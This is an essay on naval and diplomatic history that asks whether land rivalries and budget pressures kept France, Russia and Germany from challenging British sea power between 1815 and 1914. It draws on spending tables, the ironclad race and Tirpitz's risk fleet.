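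The Dutch case supports part of each argument. Being an island made a sea power hard to attack, as Blagden's view implies, and the Dutch suffered because their country was not one. Yet two major continental states sided with the Dutch, who had a land border but no ambition to rule Europe. England's part in the attack also fits Levy and Thompson's claim that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, since the English and Dutch competed for the same trade.

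Britain's case alone cannot settle how much weight each cause deserves, because Britain was an island, a trading economy and the leading naval power throughout the nineteenth century. Its island position is also part of the competing explanations, since it let Britain spend less on soldiers and more on ships. The surrounding sea could therefore have both increased British naval strength and made other states less alarmed by it.

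### Arming without allies

States can compete with a leading power without forming a coalition against it. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, find that over the past two centuries great powers have usually avoided balancing through alliances but have consistently armed and copied their rivals' military advances. They see this as support for neorealism, the theory that states must provide for their own security because no government stands above them. On this theory, a careful state prefers its own weapons to allies, who may desert it.

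Their finding makes the absence of an alliance against Britain much less informative. If great powers seldom formed firm peacetime alliances against anyone, their failure to form one against the Royal Navy needs no special explanation. Levy and Thompson's contrast between land and sea rests on five centuries that include the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon. For most of the years from 1815 to 1890, however, no state came close to conquering Europe, so even Levy and Thompson's theory predicts few coalitions on land.

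France and Russia formed an alliance in the early 1890s, mainly because they feared Germany. Its military terms dealt with an attack by Germany or one of Germany's allies, but the alliance also increased the naval danger to Britain and worried British naval planners. A count of alliances by their stated enemy would therefore not reflect its importance at sea.

Opposition to Britain is easier to see in how other states armed. France was competing, since it spent more on its navy in 1847 than in 1831, but by O'Shea's figures its spending fell from 71 to 63 per cent of Britain's. Its turn to ironclads in 1858 was a more serious attempt to overcome the British lead, and Britain's quick response is a good example of the copying that Parent and Rosato describe.

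Parent and Rosato's evidence is harder to reconcile with Britain's naval lead. They argue that since 1816 great powers have routinely achieved an effective balance in military strength with the competitors that mattered to them. If France had matched Britain at sea, Britain could not have had naval mastery. Parent and Rosato could reply that France balanced Britain with its whole military strength, or that the competitor it most needed to match was on land. The second reply returns to the argument that rivalries on land distracted Britain's competitors. Great powers did arm, but France and Russia spent most of the money on their armies.

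### Crowe's warning

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, completed a memorandum on British relations with France and Germany. In it, he explained why Britain had been able to keep a supreme navy without turning other states against it.

Crowe thought that a dominant navy ought to cause alarm. He wrote that a maritime state was "the neighbour of every country accessible by sea", so its power could reach almost anywhere. Such a state would naturally inspire jealousy and fear, and risk a general alliance against it. Britain could not survive such an alliance for long, because it was a small island that imported its food and had no mass army.

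Crowe believed that Britain had escaped this danger by making its policy serve other nations' interests. Above all, they wanted to remain independent, so Britain had to oppose any state that threatened to conquer the others. On this view, Britain's management of the continent also gave weaker states a reason to accept the Royal Navy, because it protected them. After independence, nations most valued the freedom to trade. As long as Britain championed free trade, Crowe argued, they would fear its supremacy less than that of a protectionist power.

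Levy and Thompson think a sea power is less threatening by nature, whereas Crowe thought it was threatening unless it behaved well. The leagues of 1780 and 1800 support Crowe, because the Baltic states turned against Britain over its conduct at sea. Crowe, who had Germany in mind, also warned that if one state had both the greatest army and the greatest navy, the world would be compelled to combine against it. That comes close to Blagden's argument.

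The memorandum is good evidence of how a well-placed official thought, but much weaker evidence of how foreigners thought. Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic writing, notes that the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, called it "most valuable" and wanted senior figures to read it. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the head of the Foreign Office, sent Grey a rebuttal. He wrote that a country that treats every change as a chance to gain is not much more open to criticism than one that sees every change as a menace. He also wrote that, to a foreigner who read the British press, the British Empire must look like a giant sprawled over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream.

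### Free trade and the price of British supremacy

Free trade could have made other states more tolerant of British sea power by reducing what they stood to gain from their own fleets. In the eighteenth century European empires generally kept their colonial trade for their own merchants, so a French merchant who wanted Caribbean sugar relied on the French navy to hold French islands. By the 1850s Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and the Navigation Acts, which had reserved much of its trade for British ships. Foreign merchants could sell in London and in most British colonies on much the same terms as British ones, whether or not their own states had battleships. They also benefited when the Royal Navy hunted pirates, and foreign captains could buy the Admiralty's sea charts.

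The timing fits poorly with the idea that access to British markets gave other states little reason to oppose British sea power. Britain kept both the Corn Laws and the Navigation Acts for three decades after 1815, yet it faced no hostile naval coalition in those years. In January 1860 France and Britain signed a treaty that cut tariffs on both sides. France commissioned the *Gloire* that same year, and the race in ironclads continued as the French navy tried to overtake the British one. Better access to the British market therefore did not remove France's motive to compete at sea.

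British free trade alone also cannot explain why opposition grew later, because Britain still had almost no protective tariffs in 1900, when several countries were building far larger fleets than before. Other states' expectation that British markets would stay open may have mattered more. In 1897 Canada began to favour British goods, and Britain ended a commercial treaty with Germany that stood in the way. From 1903 the politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs that would favour the whole empire. Voters rejected the idea in 1906, a year before Crowe wrote, but foreign governments could no longer assume that Britain would keep trading freely.

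Trade could also give a state a new reason to want warships. A country that sold more overseas had more to lose if Britain blockaded its ports, however low British tariffs were in peacetime. This risk was one of several motives for building the German fleet.

Some writers combine the effects of trade with those of land rivalry. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, describes Britain growing rich from trade and industry while other European countries ruined one another in war. She writes that all the continental states had to keep large armies, either to conquer or to avoid conquest. Her account fits the Napoleonic Wars, which she treats as the origin of Britain's strategy, but it fits the peace after 1815 less well, because France and Prussia were also growing richer and were not fighting each other. It also leaves open whether the continental states would have built great fleets if they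 could have disbanded those armies.

### Lack of motive or lack of means

According to the land-rivalry explanation, Britain's rivals wanted more ships but had to spend the money on soldiers. If Levy and Thompson are right, these states may have had the money and still not wanted a fleet large enough to challenge Britain. A third possibility is that they wanted such a fleet and could pay for one, but expected Britain to build more.

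All three produce a small navy. The table gives the most likely reading of several kinds of evidence about how governments made their decisions.

| Evidence | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The naval minister asks for more ships, and the government refuses because the army needs the money | Distraction |
| The threat on land eases, and the government moves money from the army to the navy | Distraction |
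| The threat on land eases, and the government cuts taxes or builds railways instead | Weak motive |
| The naval minister asks for few ships even when the treasury has a surplus | Weak motive |
| The government abandons a programme because Britain has announced a larger one | British wealth |

Even a clear refusal to pay for more ships is, on its own, consistent with both explanations. Naval ministers often wanted more ships than the rest of the government did, just as most ministers want more money for their departments. If a cabinet put the army first, it had judged that an invasion by land was the greater danger, as Levy and Thompson's theory predicts. The evidence for distraction would be stronger if the same ministers promised to pay for the ships once the frontier was safe, and then did so.

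A minister who knows that the army will get the money may not ask for a large fleet even if he wants one, so a modest request can look like a lack of interest. Private letters and early drafts of naval plans are better evidence of what he wanted than the budget he finally presented.

The kinds of ships a government ordered are limited evidence of whether it wanted to challenge Britain. A state might build small ships to guard its harbours because it had no wish to challenge Britain, or because it wanted battleships but could not afford them. Orders for long-range cruisers suggest that a government at least expected a war against British trade, but not that it hoped to take control of the sea.

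Portal's French naval programme of 1820 is a partial test of this argument. Portal wanted more money than the government could provide, so the naval ministry had a motive to build. Attributing the shortfall to land rivalries would also require evidence that the government refused him to fund the army on the frontier, and not because of its debts or its reluctance to raise taxes.

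## France and Russia, 1815–1905: did threats on land shrink their fleets?

In 1820, the French government refused to fund Portal's naval programme in full. France was still recovering from defeat. According to Weapons and Warfare, the navy had lost almost a third of its ships of the line when Napoleon's empire fell, and the bankrupt state owed the victors an enormous indemnity. Money for ships was short because of the cost of past wars, rather than because a neighbour was growing stronger and forcing France to spend on its army instead of its navy.

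Similarly, the Crimean War exhausted Russia's finances, and a depression then lasted until the mid-1860s (Stepanov 2018). The peace treaty also barred Russia from keeping a battle fleet in the Black Sea until 1871. The weakness of the Russian navy in the 1860s is therefore poor evidence that Russia feared its neighbours too much to build ships.

### Budgets and threats

If threats on land kept the French and Russian fleets small, naval spending should have risen when the land frontier became safer and fallen when it became more dangerous. In about 1904 the MP Walter Runciman asked the War Office and the Admiralty what France, Germany and Russia had spent on their armies and navies. In replies printed in Hansard, the War Office gave army budgets from 1880, and the Admiralty gave naval budgets from 1889, or from 1890 for France, under the title *Naval Expenditure for France, Germany, and Russia*.

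The table combines these figures with the earlier French ones. The 1820 row uses a rate of 25 francs to the pound to convert the 50 million francs Portal received and the estimated army spending.

| Year | State | Army (£ million) | Navy (£ million) | Naval share | Main threats on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | France | 9.2 (estimate) | 2.0, with colonies | 18% | The powers that had defeated Napoleon |
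| 1831 | France | — | 3.0 | — | Prussia and Austria, during the Belgian crisis |
| 1847 | France | — | 5.0 | — | Prussia on the Rhine, Austria in Italy |
| 1880 | France | 29.4 | — | — | Germany |
| 1890 | France | 28.4 | 8.1 | 22% | Germany, allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy |
| 1900 | France | 25.8 | 12.5 | 33% | Germany, but France now had Russia as an ally |
| 1903 | France | 27.6 | 12.5 | 31% | Germany |
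| 1880 | Russia | 21.1 | — | — | Austria-Hungary; a campaign in Central Asia |
| 1890 | Russia | 25.3 | 4.3 | 14% | Germany, which had just let a treaty with Russia lapse |
| 1900 | Russia | 36.8 | 11.0 | 23% | Germany and Austria-Hungary; fighting in Manchuria |
| 1903 | Russia | 36.6 | 12.3 | 25% | Japan in Korea and Manchuria, as well as Germany |

The War Office would not guarantee its figures, and it warned that naval budgets paid for some coastal forts. Its French figures leave out troops in the colonies, which cost £3.9 million in 1900–01 according to Hansard's *Military Expenditure of the Great Powers*. Adding this cost lowers the French naval share for 1900 from 33 per cent to about 30 per cent.

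Neither the French nor the Russian navy shrank in the 1890s, although Germany remained as dangerous as ever. The French moved money from the army to the navy, while the Russians spent more on both. The earlier rows contain too little data to test the prediction, but the race to build ironclads after 1858 provides much better evidence.

### The ironclad race, 1858–1865

Napoleon III, emperor of the French from 1852, wanted to redraw the map of Europe and gain territory for France in Belgium, Savoy and the Rhineland. Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that Napoleon built a modern fleet to pressure Britain into supporting these plans, not to invade it. The new ships were meant to threaten the British dockyards, whose old guns could do little against armour. Spending on the fleet could therefore serve French ambitions on land, and did not always divert money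 from them.

Ross reports that the French naval budget grew by more than 30 per cent in six years while the army budget stagnated. He finds no good economic reason for the increase, since about two thirds of France's trade in 1858 was with Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain. The British fleet had also been getting weaker. He attributes the increase to the emperor's fascination with warships and his need for prestige at home.

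According to Lambert's list of ships, France ordered four ironclads in 1858 and two larger ones in June 1859, after Britain had ordered the *Warrior*. In November 1860 it ordered ten more, with a special credit of 100 million francs, or £4 million. Ross writes that France had built 26 ironclads by the end of the decade.

France kept laying down ironclads while it fought Austria in northern Italy from April to July 1859, the opposite of what we would expect if war on land distracted it from its navy. Lambert dates the start of work on the *Solferino* to 24 June 1859, the day of the battle it was named after.

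Britain was slow to respond because the Admiralty knew that British industry could build faster than the French once the design was settled. It had let the French take the first risks with armour, and it wanted to try the *Warrior* at sea before ordering many more ships like it. William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, also argued with the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, over the cost of defence. Gladstone and his allies wanted to save money by bringing ships home from distant stations and moving sooner from wood to iron.

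Ross recounts that Britain raised its planned total of ironclads from four to fifteen between October 1860 and August 1861. Five of the additional ships were wooden battleships already under construction, which the dockyards armoured to catch up quickly. The first of them, the *Royal Oak*, was ready in May 1863, almost two years before any of the ten French ships it was supposed to counter.

The next table gives the number of seagoing ironclads in service, using Lambert's main lists. It leaves out coast-defence ships and the small ironclads he lists separately.

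| End of year | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 |

The French and British ironclad fleets were much closer in number than the usual story of a quick British victory suggests. France had more ironclads again at the end of 1865, after it had largely given up the race. Lambert still dates undisputed British superiority to 1864, which makes sense only if quality mattered more than numbers. Ross notes that British ironclads were over 50 per cent larger than French ones. British armour plate was also at least 25 per cent stronger. By the end of 1863 French naval guns were useless against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any French ironclad.

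Britain paid for this without much difficulty. Naval spending rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861, then fell to £10.8 million by 1864. Income tax rose from five pence in the pound to nine in 1859 and to ten in 1860. But Lambert shows that ironclads caused little of the increase. Britain ordered about four a year, for roughly £1 million in total, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000. Ironclads therefore added at most about £400,000 a year, or 0.04 per cent of a national product of £1 billion. Most of the other money went on sailors and squadrons outside Europe.

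### Why France gave up

In December 1861 Napoleon III gave up his power to raise extra money without consulting the French parliament. Lambert thinks this effectively ended the race. The emperor had gambled that a cheap fleet would make Britain cooperate. Once Britain showed it would keep building, France lacked the money and industry to continue. The ten ships of 1860 did not enter service until 1865–1867. Ross similarly concludes that Britain's superior finances and industry ended French hopes of a lasting lead by the early 1860s, and that France had accepted defeat by the middle of the decade.

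Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the most obvious distractions on land, came too late to have ended France's naval race with Britain, which was over by about 1865. Nor was a growing army taking money from the navy, since Ross says the army budget had stagnated. France gave up the race mainly because Britain could outbuild it.

A more modest argument for distraction is still possible. Without a large army to pay for, France might have stayed in the naval race for longer and forced Britain to spend far more than £400,000 a year in reply. Ross puts the British economy in 1860 at about 40 per cent larger than the French one, so France had to give its navy a 40 per cent larger share of national income just to match British spending. That would have been difficult but not impossible without a large army. France would still have had to overcome Britain's lead in iron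 shipbuilding, and Britain could have raised its spending several times over.

Threats on the continent also made a naval war riskier for France. Lambert notes that France had to expect the German powers to take advantage of any war it fought with Britain, as they had in the crisis of 1840. A French minister could therefore want a fleet to put pressure on Britain but be unwilling to risk using it. This helped Britain without reducing the number of French ships.

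Ross argues that the naval programme contributed to the French defeat in 1870 by taking money and attention from the army. The loss of attention mattered more, because by his own account the army was poorly administered and the emperor failed to reform its recruitment and training. More money would not have fixed those faults unless someone had used it well, and the expensive years of the naval race had ended about five years before the war.

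### French naval policy after 1871

After its defeat in 1871, France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine and had to pay an indemnity of five billion francs. With a united Germany on its border, it had more reason to spend on soldiers than at any time since 1815. According to Weapons and Warfare, French admirals always had to compete with the generals after 1870. If threats on land shrank the French fleet, the effect should be easiest to see in these years.

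The size of France's army budget fits the idea that threats on land shrank its fleet. At 25 francs to the pound, the French army cost about 735 million francs in 1880. Liberty Fund's *French Government Budgets 1848-49* puts all French government spending in those years at about 1,287 million francs, so the army alone cost more than half that amount in 1880.

But the French state had also become much larger. Liberty Fund reports that government spending had been around 9 or 10 per cent of national product for half a century. It doubled to about 18 per cent after 1870, then stayed around 16 per cent from 1880 to 1914. Higher taxes and borrowing allowed France to rebuild its army without abandoning its navy. By 1890 naval spending was over 60 per cent higher than in 1847. Germany's rise probably kept the French fleet smaller than it could have been, but did not stop it growing over the long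 run.

French shipbuilding did slow around the time of the war with Prussia. Of the four large ironclads that Lambert's list dates to July 1865, the first entered service in July 1870, the second in 1872, the third in 1875 and the last, the *Friedland*, in 1876. The *Gloire* had taken less than two and a half years from order to service. The war must have delayed the later ships, but it does not explain the whole delay, because the *Friedland* was still not ready to launch when war broke out, five years after work on it began. France had already lost much of its enthusiasm for racing Britain by then.

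France also looked for a cheaper way to fight at sea. A group of officers and writers known as the Jeune École, or "young school", argued that torpedo boats and fast cruisers could hurt a stronger naval power without defeating its battleships. Cruisers would attack British merchant ships, and torpedo boats would make a close blockade too dangerous. Ross approves of this strategy as a cheap way to protect French interests while France concentrated on its army.

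The popularity of these ideas is ambiguous evidence that threats on land shrank the French fleet. Fear of Germany made a cheap navy attractive, but so did being outbuilt by richer British shipyards. Shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation, because a French minister returned to the same strategy in 1902, when the navy had 50% more money than in 1890.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute covers a longer period and identifies four major French attempts to become a sea power, all of which failed. It argues that the best explanation for France's continental outlook is its leaders' preoccupation with the land frontier. This preoccupation included opportunities as well as threats, so it can account for Napoleon III's designs on the Rhineland. The article also mentions weak governments, poor public finance and bad relations between the army and navy, which would have damaged French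 fleets even if Germany had stayed divided.

Short-term changes in the German threat are harder to see in the French figures. Between 1886 and 1888, amid talk of war in both countries, German army spending jumped from £19.8 million to £36.3 million. French army spending rose by only £0.9 million in 1887 and fell by £2 million in 1888. Hansard's table may leave out special credits, but on these figures the French army was a large expense that did not rise and fall with each crisis, which fits standing distraction better than active distraction.

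### Two fleets against Britain in the 1890s

Britain's position at sea worsened quickly in the 1890s. In 1893, Ross writes, Britain had almost as many battleships as all the other great powers combined. By 1897 it had only about two thirds as many.

These ratios also include other countries that were building battleships, among them Germany, Italy and the United States. Britain could have two thirds as many battleships as all other countries combined and still meet the two-power standard. But the change is too large to ignore, and it happened while armies in Europe were growing.

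France and Russia were also spending heavily on new ships. In September 1893 a minister told the Commons, according to Hansard, that France planned to spend £2.9 million on new construction that year and Russia £1.7 million. Britain planned to spend just under £3 million, only 65 per cent of their combined total, which helps explain the naval alarm of that year. The figure understates Britain's strength, because the programme of 1889 had just given it many new ships and was nearing its end.

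France paid for a larger fleet chiefly by spending less on its army. Its combined spending on the two services rose only 5 per cent, from £36.5 million in 1890 to £38.3 million in 1900. Russia's combined spending rose from £29.6 million in 1890 to £49 million in 1903, so it could afford many more ships and soldiers.

The navy's share of the Russian state budget rose as well. If it had stayed at its 1890 level of 14 per cent, growth in the budget would have raised naval spending by about £2.8 million. Naval spending rose by £8.1 million, and the other £5.3 million came from the navy's larger share. The government had become more interested in sea power while it still had Germany and Austria-Hungary on its western border.

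*Financiers and Generals*, a study of Russian debates on military spending from the 1860s to the early 1890s, describes a long confrontation between the finance and war ministries. The army and navy were competing with a finance minister who wanted to hold down total spending, as well as with each other, so cutting the army would not necessarily have paid for ships.

### Did the alliance of 1894 pay for ships?

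France and Russia reached a political understanding in August 1891, drafted a military convention a year later and brought it into force in January 1894. Germany now had to plan for a war on two fronts. If this made the French government feel safer, it could have moved money to the navy.

The best evidence in the French budgets for the argument that the land frontier held the navy back comes from 1890 to 1894. Army spending fell by £3.1 million in those years, while naval spending rose by £2.8 million. That increase was equal to only a tenth of the army's budget, but it raised the navy's much smaller budget by 35 per cent.

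The timing is less convincing. Over half of the increase in naval spending came by 1892, before the alliance was in force. The French may already have felt safer after the understanding of 1891, but they must have decided on some of the ships they were paying for before then. Britain's large naval programme of 1889 also gave France a reason to build. From 1894 to 1897, once the alliance was secure, French naval spending fell by 5 per cent.

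French naval spending rose again by about a third between 1897 and 1899, while army spending barely changed. Britain and France nearly went to war in the autumn of 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. This crisis explains the 1899 peak better than any new sense of safety from Germany.

The alliance may have helped by letting France avoid an increase in army spending. From 1891 to 1901 the German army budget grew by £5.6 million, the Russian by £10.9 million and the French by only £0.7 million. Russia was paying for much of the added strength facing Germany. France could therefore spend another £3.8 million a year on its navy without falling further behind on land, if it trusted its ally.

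France still kept an army about as large as Germany's, although Germany had far more people. Hansard (1904) gives peacetime strengths of 602,120 for France and 600,000 for Germany. The alliance made the constant distraction of a rival on land easier to bear but did not end it. Hansard's army table also lists £6.4 million for new field guns in 1896–1899 but does not make clear which country spent it. Even if France did, adding the average of £1.6 million a year would still leave French army spending below its 1890 level.

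The alliance at first had the opposite effect on Russia. The convention committed it to put at least 700,000 men in the field against Germany, and in 1894 alone army spending rose by £4.5 million while the naval budget hardly changed. French investors were lending heavily to the Russian government, which made it easier to pay for soldiers and, later, for ships.

Russia's main naval increase began in 1897, when the budget rose by £2.3 million. The Times' *The World's Navies* (1909) records a special Russian naval credit of £11.5 million for 1897–1901, outside the ordinary totals. That is also £2.3 million a year, so the Admiralty's figures probably include it. Japan had defeated China in 1895, and Russia wanted a Pacific fleet to support its expansion into Manchuria. Its naval building followed this new rivalry in Asia much more closely than the alliance in Europe.

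### How good were the two fleets?

Larger budgets did not necessarily produce fleets that could beat the Royal Navy. Matthew Seligmann's *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* shows that by the turn of the century Britain's Naval Intelligence Department had a low opinion of the French and Russian navies. Until the mid-1890s the Admiralty had worried about Russia, partly because it lacked reliable information, but better reports made it more confident.

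British naval attachés, officers who reported on foreign fleets, found fault with almost every part of the Russian navy. In 1898 one reported that its shipyards could not build fast enough. Another wrote that many cadets had joined because their parents wanted someone else to pay for their education. Reports on the Black Sea Fleet described worn boilers, old guns and stolen stores. In 1903 Captain Somerset Calthorpe noted that the fleet was laid up for eight months of every year and spent little of the other four at sea.

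Rear Admiral Reginald Custance, who became director of naval intelligence in 1899, concluded that the Russian navy was "an artificial production" that lacked the merchant fleet and seafaring population to support a long war. He hoped the Black Sea Fleet would enter the Mediterranean, where the British could destroy it.

The French had better crews but no settled policy. A new minister could cancel a predecessor's ships or change their designs, so vessels took years to finish and often differed even within one class. From 1899 to 1902, Jean de Lanessan provided some continuity through a programme built around battleships. His successor, Camille Pelletan, preferred cruisers and submarines and delayed Lanessan's battleships by years. This waste came from changes of government and disagreements about how to fight a naval war, and had little to do with fear of Germany.

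Chao (2020) argues in *Winning Silver* that continental powers succeed at sea when they keep investing in their navies despite threats on land and avoid using their fleets in ways that antagonise the leading navy. France did neither very well. It repeatedly aimed its fleet at Britain and kept changing its mind about what kind of fleet to build. Much of its naval spending therefore bought less strength than the budget suggests.

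Britain worried most that the French and Russian fleets would join up in the Mediterranean. In 1898 the Admiralty told its commander there that the two would be operating from bases 2,000 miles apart, so he should be able to defeat one before the other arrived. The French and Russians also had doubts about combining their fleets: French naval staff thought that the badly handled Russian squadrons would only slow them down, and a Russian admiral advised against operating jointly without knowing French plans and tactics.

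Some in the Royal Navy disagreed. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who took command in the Mediterranean in 1899, immediately asked for eight or nine more battleships. Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, complained that such calculations counted no assets for Britain and no liabilities for its enemies. In March 1901 he wrote that "we ought certainly to defeat France and Russia".

Seligmann attributes the disagreement to the men's jobs. A commander answered for one sea and wanted more ships there, while the Admiralty had to divide the fleet across the world. This is a good reason to doubt Fisher's warnings, and Fisher did become calmer about France and Russia after he moved to the Admiralty in 1904. But the Admiralty also had a motive to play down the threat, since that made it easier to refuse requests for ships. Its judgements also date mostly from 1898 onwards, so they cannot show that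 the alarms of 1884, 1888 and 1893 were groundless at the time.

If Seligmann is right, British supremacy around 1900 depended less on French and Russian armies than the spending figures suggest. France and Russia together spent around £23 million a year on their navies, and the Admiralty still expected to win. More money would have bought them more ships, but it would not quickly have given them a settled policy, experienced crews or better dockyards.

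### Russia's separate seas

However much it spent, Russia also needed separate fleets in the Baltic, the Black Sea and, by the 1890s, the Pacific. Treaties closed the straits at Constantinople to warships, so the Black Sea Fleet could not count on getting out. Ships from the Baltic had to sail most of the way around the world to reach the Pacific.

Lanchester's square law gives an idea of how much dividing a fleet weakens it. Suppose Russia has 30 identical battleships in three fleets of ten, and an enemy has a single fleet of 20. Together, the 30 would beat the 20. But if the enemy meets the three fleets one after another, it wins the first battle with about 17 ships left, the second with 14 and the third with ten, and Russia loses all its ships despite starting with 50% more than its enemy.

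Geography, rather than rivalry on land, divided Russia's fleet. Spending on the army did not stop Russia from buying these ships, but Russia could not bring them together. Britain benefited from this division, and would have done so even if Germany and Austria-Hungary had posed no threat to Russia.

Slow building made things worse. Seligmann gives the example of two Black Sea battleships of the *Evstafi* class, which Russia ordered in 1903 but did not put into service until 1911, after the *Dreadnought* had made them obsolete.

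In February 1904 Japan attacked the Russian squadron at Port Arthur, in Manchuria. Russia had a major war on land and needed its navy more than ever, because Japan had to bring its army across the sea. The Black Sea Fleet stayed where it was. The main Baltic squadron left in October, fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea by mistake, and took seven months to reach the Far East. By the time it arrived, Port Arthur had fallen and the squadron there had been lost. The Japanese destroyed the Baltic squadron at Tsushima in May 1905.

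Russia's fleet shrank because Japan sank or captured much of it, not because the army had taken its money beforehand. Russia spent £12.3 million on its navy in 1903 and £8.9 million in 1907, according to the Admiralty and The Times. Spending was back above £10 million in 1908, but The Times records only 1,834 tons of new construction for that year.

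## Germany, 1898–1914: could one state pay for a great army and a great fleet?

If Britain's lead depended on its rivals having to choose between soldiers and ships, a state rich enough to buy both should have ended it. Germany was the most likely to do so. It had one of the strongest armies in Europe, and Ross reports that German output grew by 44 per cent between 1880 and 1900, while Britain's grew by less than 30 per cent. In 1900 the British economy was still nearly a third larger than Germany's.

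### Caprivi puts the army first

For its first 25 years the German navy had modest duties. *The German School of Naval Thought* (Hobson, 1996) lists them as preventing invasion from the sea, hampering a close blockade and keeping enemy ships from shelling coastal towns. Albrecht von Stosch, the first head of the Admiralty, wanted cruisers to protect German merchants overseas, but he did not think the navy could face a major European fleet in home waters.

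His successor, Leo von Caprivi, ran the Admiralty from 1883 to 1888 and became chancellor in 1890. He gave the army absolute priority in money and strategy, because he expected fighting on land to decide any war with France or Russia. But he saw one danger at sea, because Germany increasingly needed imported food and raw materials, and losing them could weaken the army in a long war.

Caprivi did not think a larger fleet would solve this problem. The British Isles lay across the routes to the Atlantic, and he thought even France could close off the North Sea. The German navy might keep an enemy from blockading the coast at close range, but it could not break a blockade farther out. He hoped fast merchant steamers would slip through the blockade to the waters the navy could hold.

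German trade gave Caprivi another reason to put the army first. According to Ross, over 60 per cent of that trade in 1895 was with European neighbours, and trade with the colonies was insignificant. The most valuable overseas trade was with the United States, and he believed that Germany could not protect it anyway.

While he was chancellor, German spending on new warships and their guns fell from £1.84 million in 1890–91 to £0.97 million in 1894–95, when Britain spent about £5.1 million, according to Hansard (1911).

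Caprivi's policy is unusually clear evidence that land rivalries drew German resources away from the navy, because he put the army first and gave the threat from France and Russia as his reason. But he also thought geography would make a large fleet useless against a distant blockade. Safer land frontiers would have freed money for ships, but Britain would still have been well placed to impose such a blockade.

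### Tirpitz's risk fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897, wanted a large battle fleet in the North Sea. The Navy Law of April 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle* (1900) printed a draft of the second law that January. The draft added a fleet flagship and two squadrons of eight battleships each. Germany laid down 12 battleships between 1900 and 1905, by Ross's count.

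Tirpitz's "risk theory" held that Germany did not have to match the Royal Navy, only to build a fleet strong enough to do it serious damage even in defeat. Britain might win the battle but lose so many ships that France and Russia could then overpower what remained. Fearing this, Britain would avoid war with Germany and make concessions to it overseas. According to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023), a fleet about two thirds the size of Britain's may have met Tirpitz's minimum requirement.

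Battleship numbers for 1904 show how the theory was supposed to work. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, counts 39 British battleships, including those under construction, against 24 German, 22 Russian and 17 French. If all the ships were identical and Lanchester's square law held, Britain would destroy the German fleet and have about 31 battleships left, enough to fight France or Russia but not both, since together they had 39.

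The plan suited a state that also had to pay for a great army. Germany could build a smaller fleet than Britain's and rely on other countries' ships to make it dangerous. But the plan then depended on France and Russia keeping strong fleets and remaining hostile to Britain. Russia lost 15 battleships in its war with Japan, leaving it and France with 24 by the same count, fewer than the 31 Britain would have had left after fighting Germany. Britain also settled its disputes with both countries. The risk theory had largely failed by 1907, before Germany had completed its first dreadnought.

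The fleet was also in danger while it was still small. German leaders feared a "Copenhagen", a surprise British attack like those on the Danish fleet a century earlier. Ross notes that Sir John Fisher and Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, advocated such an attack.

Skold also argues that the German fleet was supposed to deter a close blockade, which new weapons and tactics had already made too dangerous for the British, and that it did nothing to prevent the distant blockade that had worried Caprivi.

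Security on land poorly explains Germany's decision to build a great fleet. Germany adopted the Navy Laws after the alliance between France and Russia had exposed it to a possible war on two fronts. Ross emphasises Kaiser Wilhelm II's obsession with ships and his government's need for popular support. The Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, had over a million members and associates by 1907. Hobson adds that naval officers no longer wanted to be overshadowed by the army. 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) describes the laws as part of an attempt to make Germany a world power, with Britain as the intended opponent.

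German ambition is also hard to reconcile with the view that other states had little reason to oppose a sea power. Although Britain was not threatening to invade Germany, its navy could interfere with German trade and limit German expansion overseas, and Wilhelm and Tirpitz considered that reason enough to build a fleet.

Spending began to rise slightly before the first law. According to Hansard, German spending on new warships nearly doubled in 1897–98, to £2.5 million, and reached £4.7 million in 1902–03. British spending rose from £6.8 million to £9.8 million between those two years, so Britain went from spending 2.8 times as much as Germany to 2.1 times as much.

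### How much went to the navy?

Ross's figures for the German budgets seem to contradict one another. He writes that the naval budget grew by 137 per cent from 1904 to 1912 and the army budget by 47 per cent. He also says naval spending rose from 20 per cent of army spending in 1889 to nearly 55 per cent in 1911. But he puts the navy's share of German defence spending at only 19 to 26 per cent in the decade before the war, compared with 60 per cent in Britain.

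Part of the confusion arises because naval spending can be expressed as a percentage of army spending or of the two combined. A navy that costs £55 for every £100 spent on the army takes 55/155, or about 35 per cent, of the combined total. That is still well above 26 per cent, so the ratio for 1911 and the range for the decade cannot both be right.

A yearly series shows the years in which the range does not hold. Brose gives German army spending for every year from 1904 to 1913, drawing on work by the historians David Herrmann and David Stevenson, but total naval spending only for 1904 and 1913. The naval figures for the other years in this table are estimates.

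| Year | Army (£ million) | Navy (£ million) | Naval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 36.6 | 10.7 | 23% |
| 1905 | 39.7 | 12 (estimate) | 23% |
| 1906 | 41.5 | 13.5 (estimate) | 25% |
| 1907 | 46.0 | 15 (estimate) | 25% |
| 1908 | 47.0 | 17 (estimate) | 27% |
| 1909 | 49.0 | 19.5 (estimate) | 28% |
| 1910 | 47.3 | 21.5 (estimate) | 31% |
| 1911 | 46.9 | 24.5 (estimate) | 34% |
| 1912 | 52.1 | 24 (estimate) | 32% |
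| 1913 | 78.3 | 23.8 | 23% |

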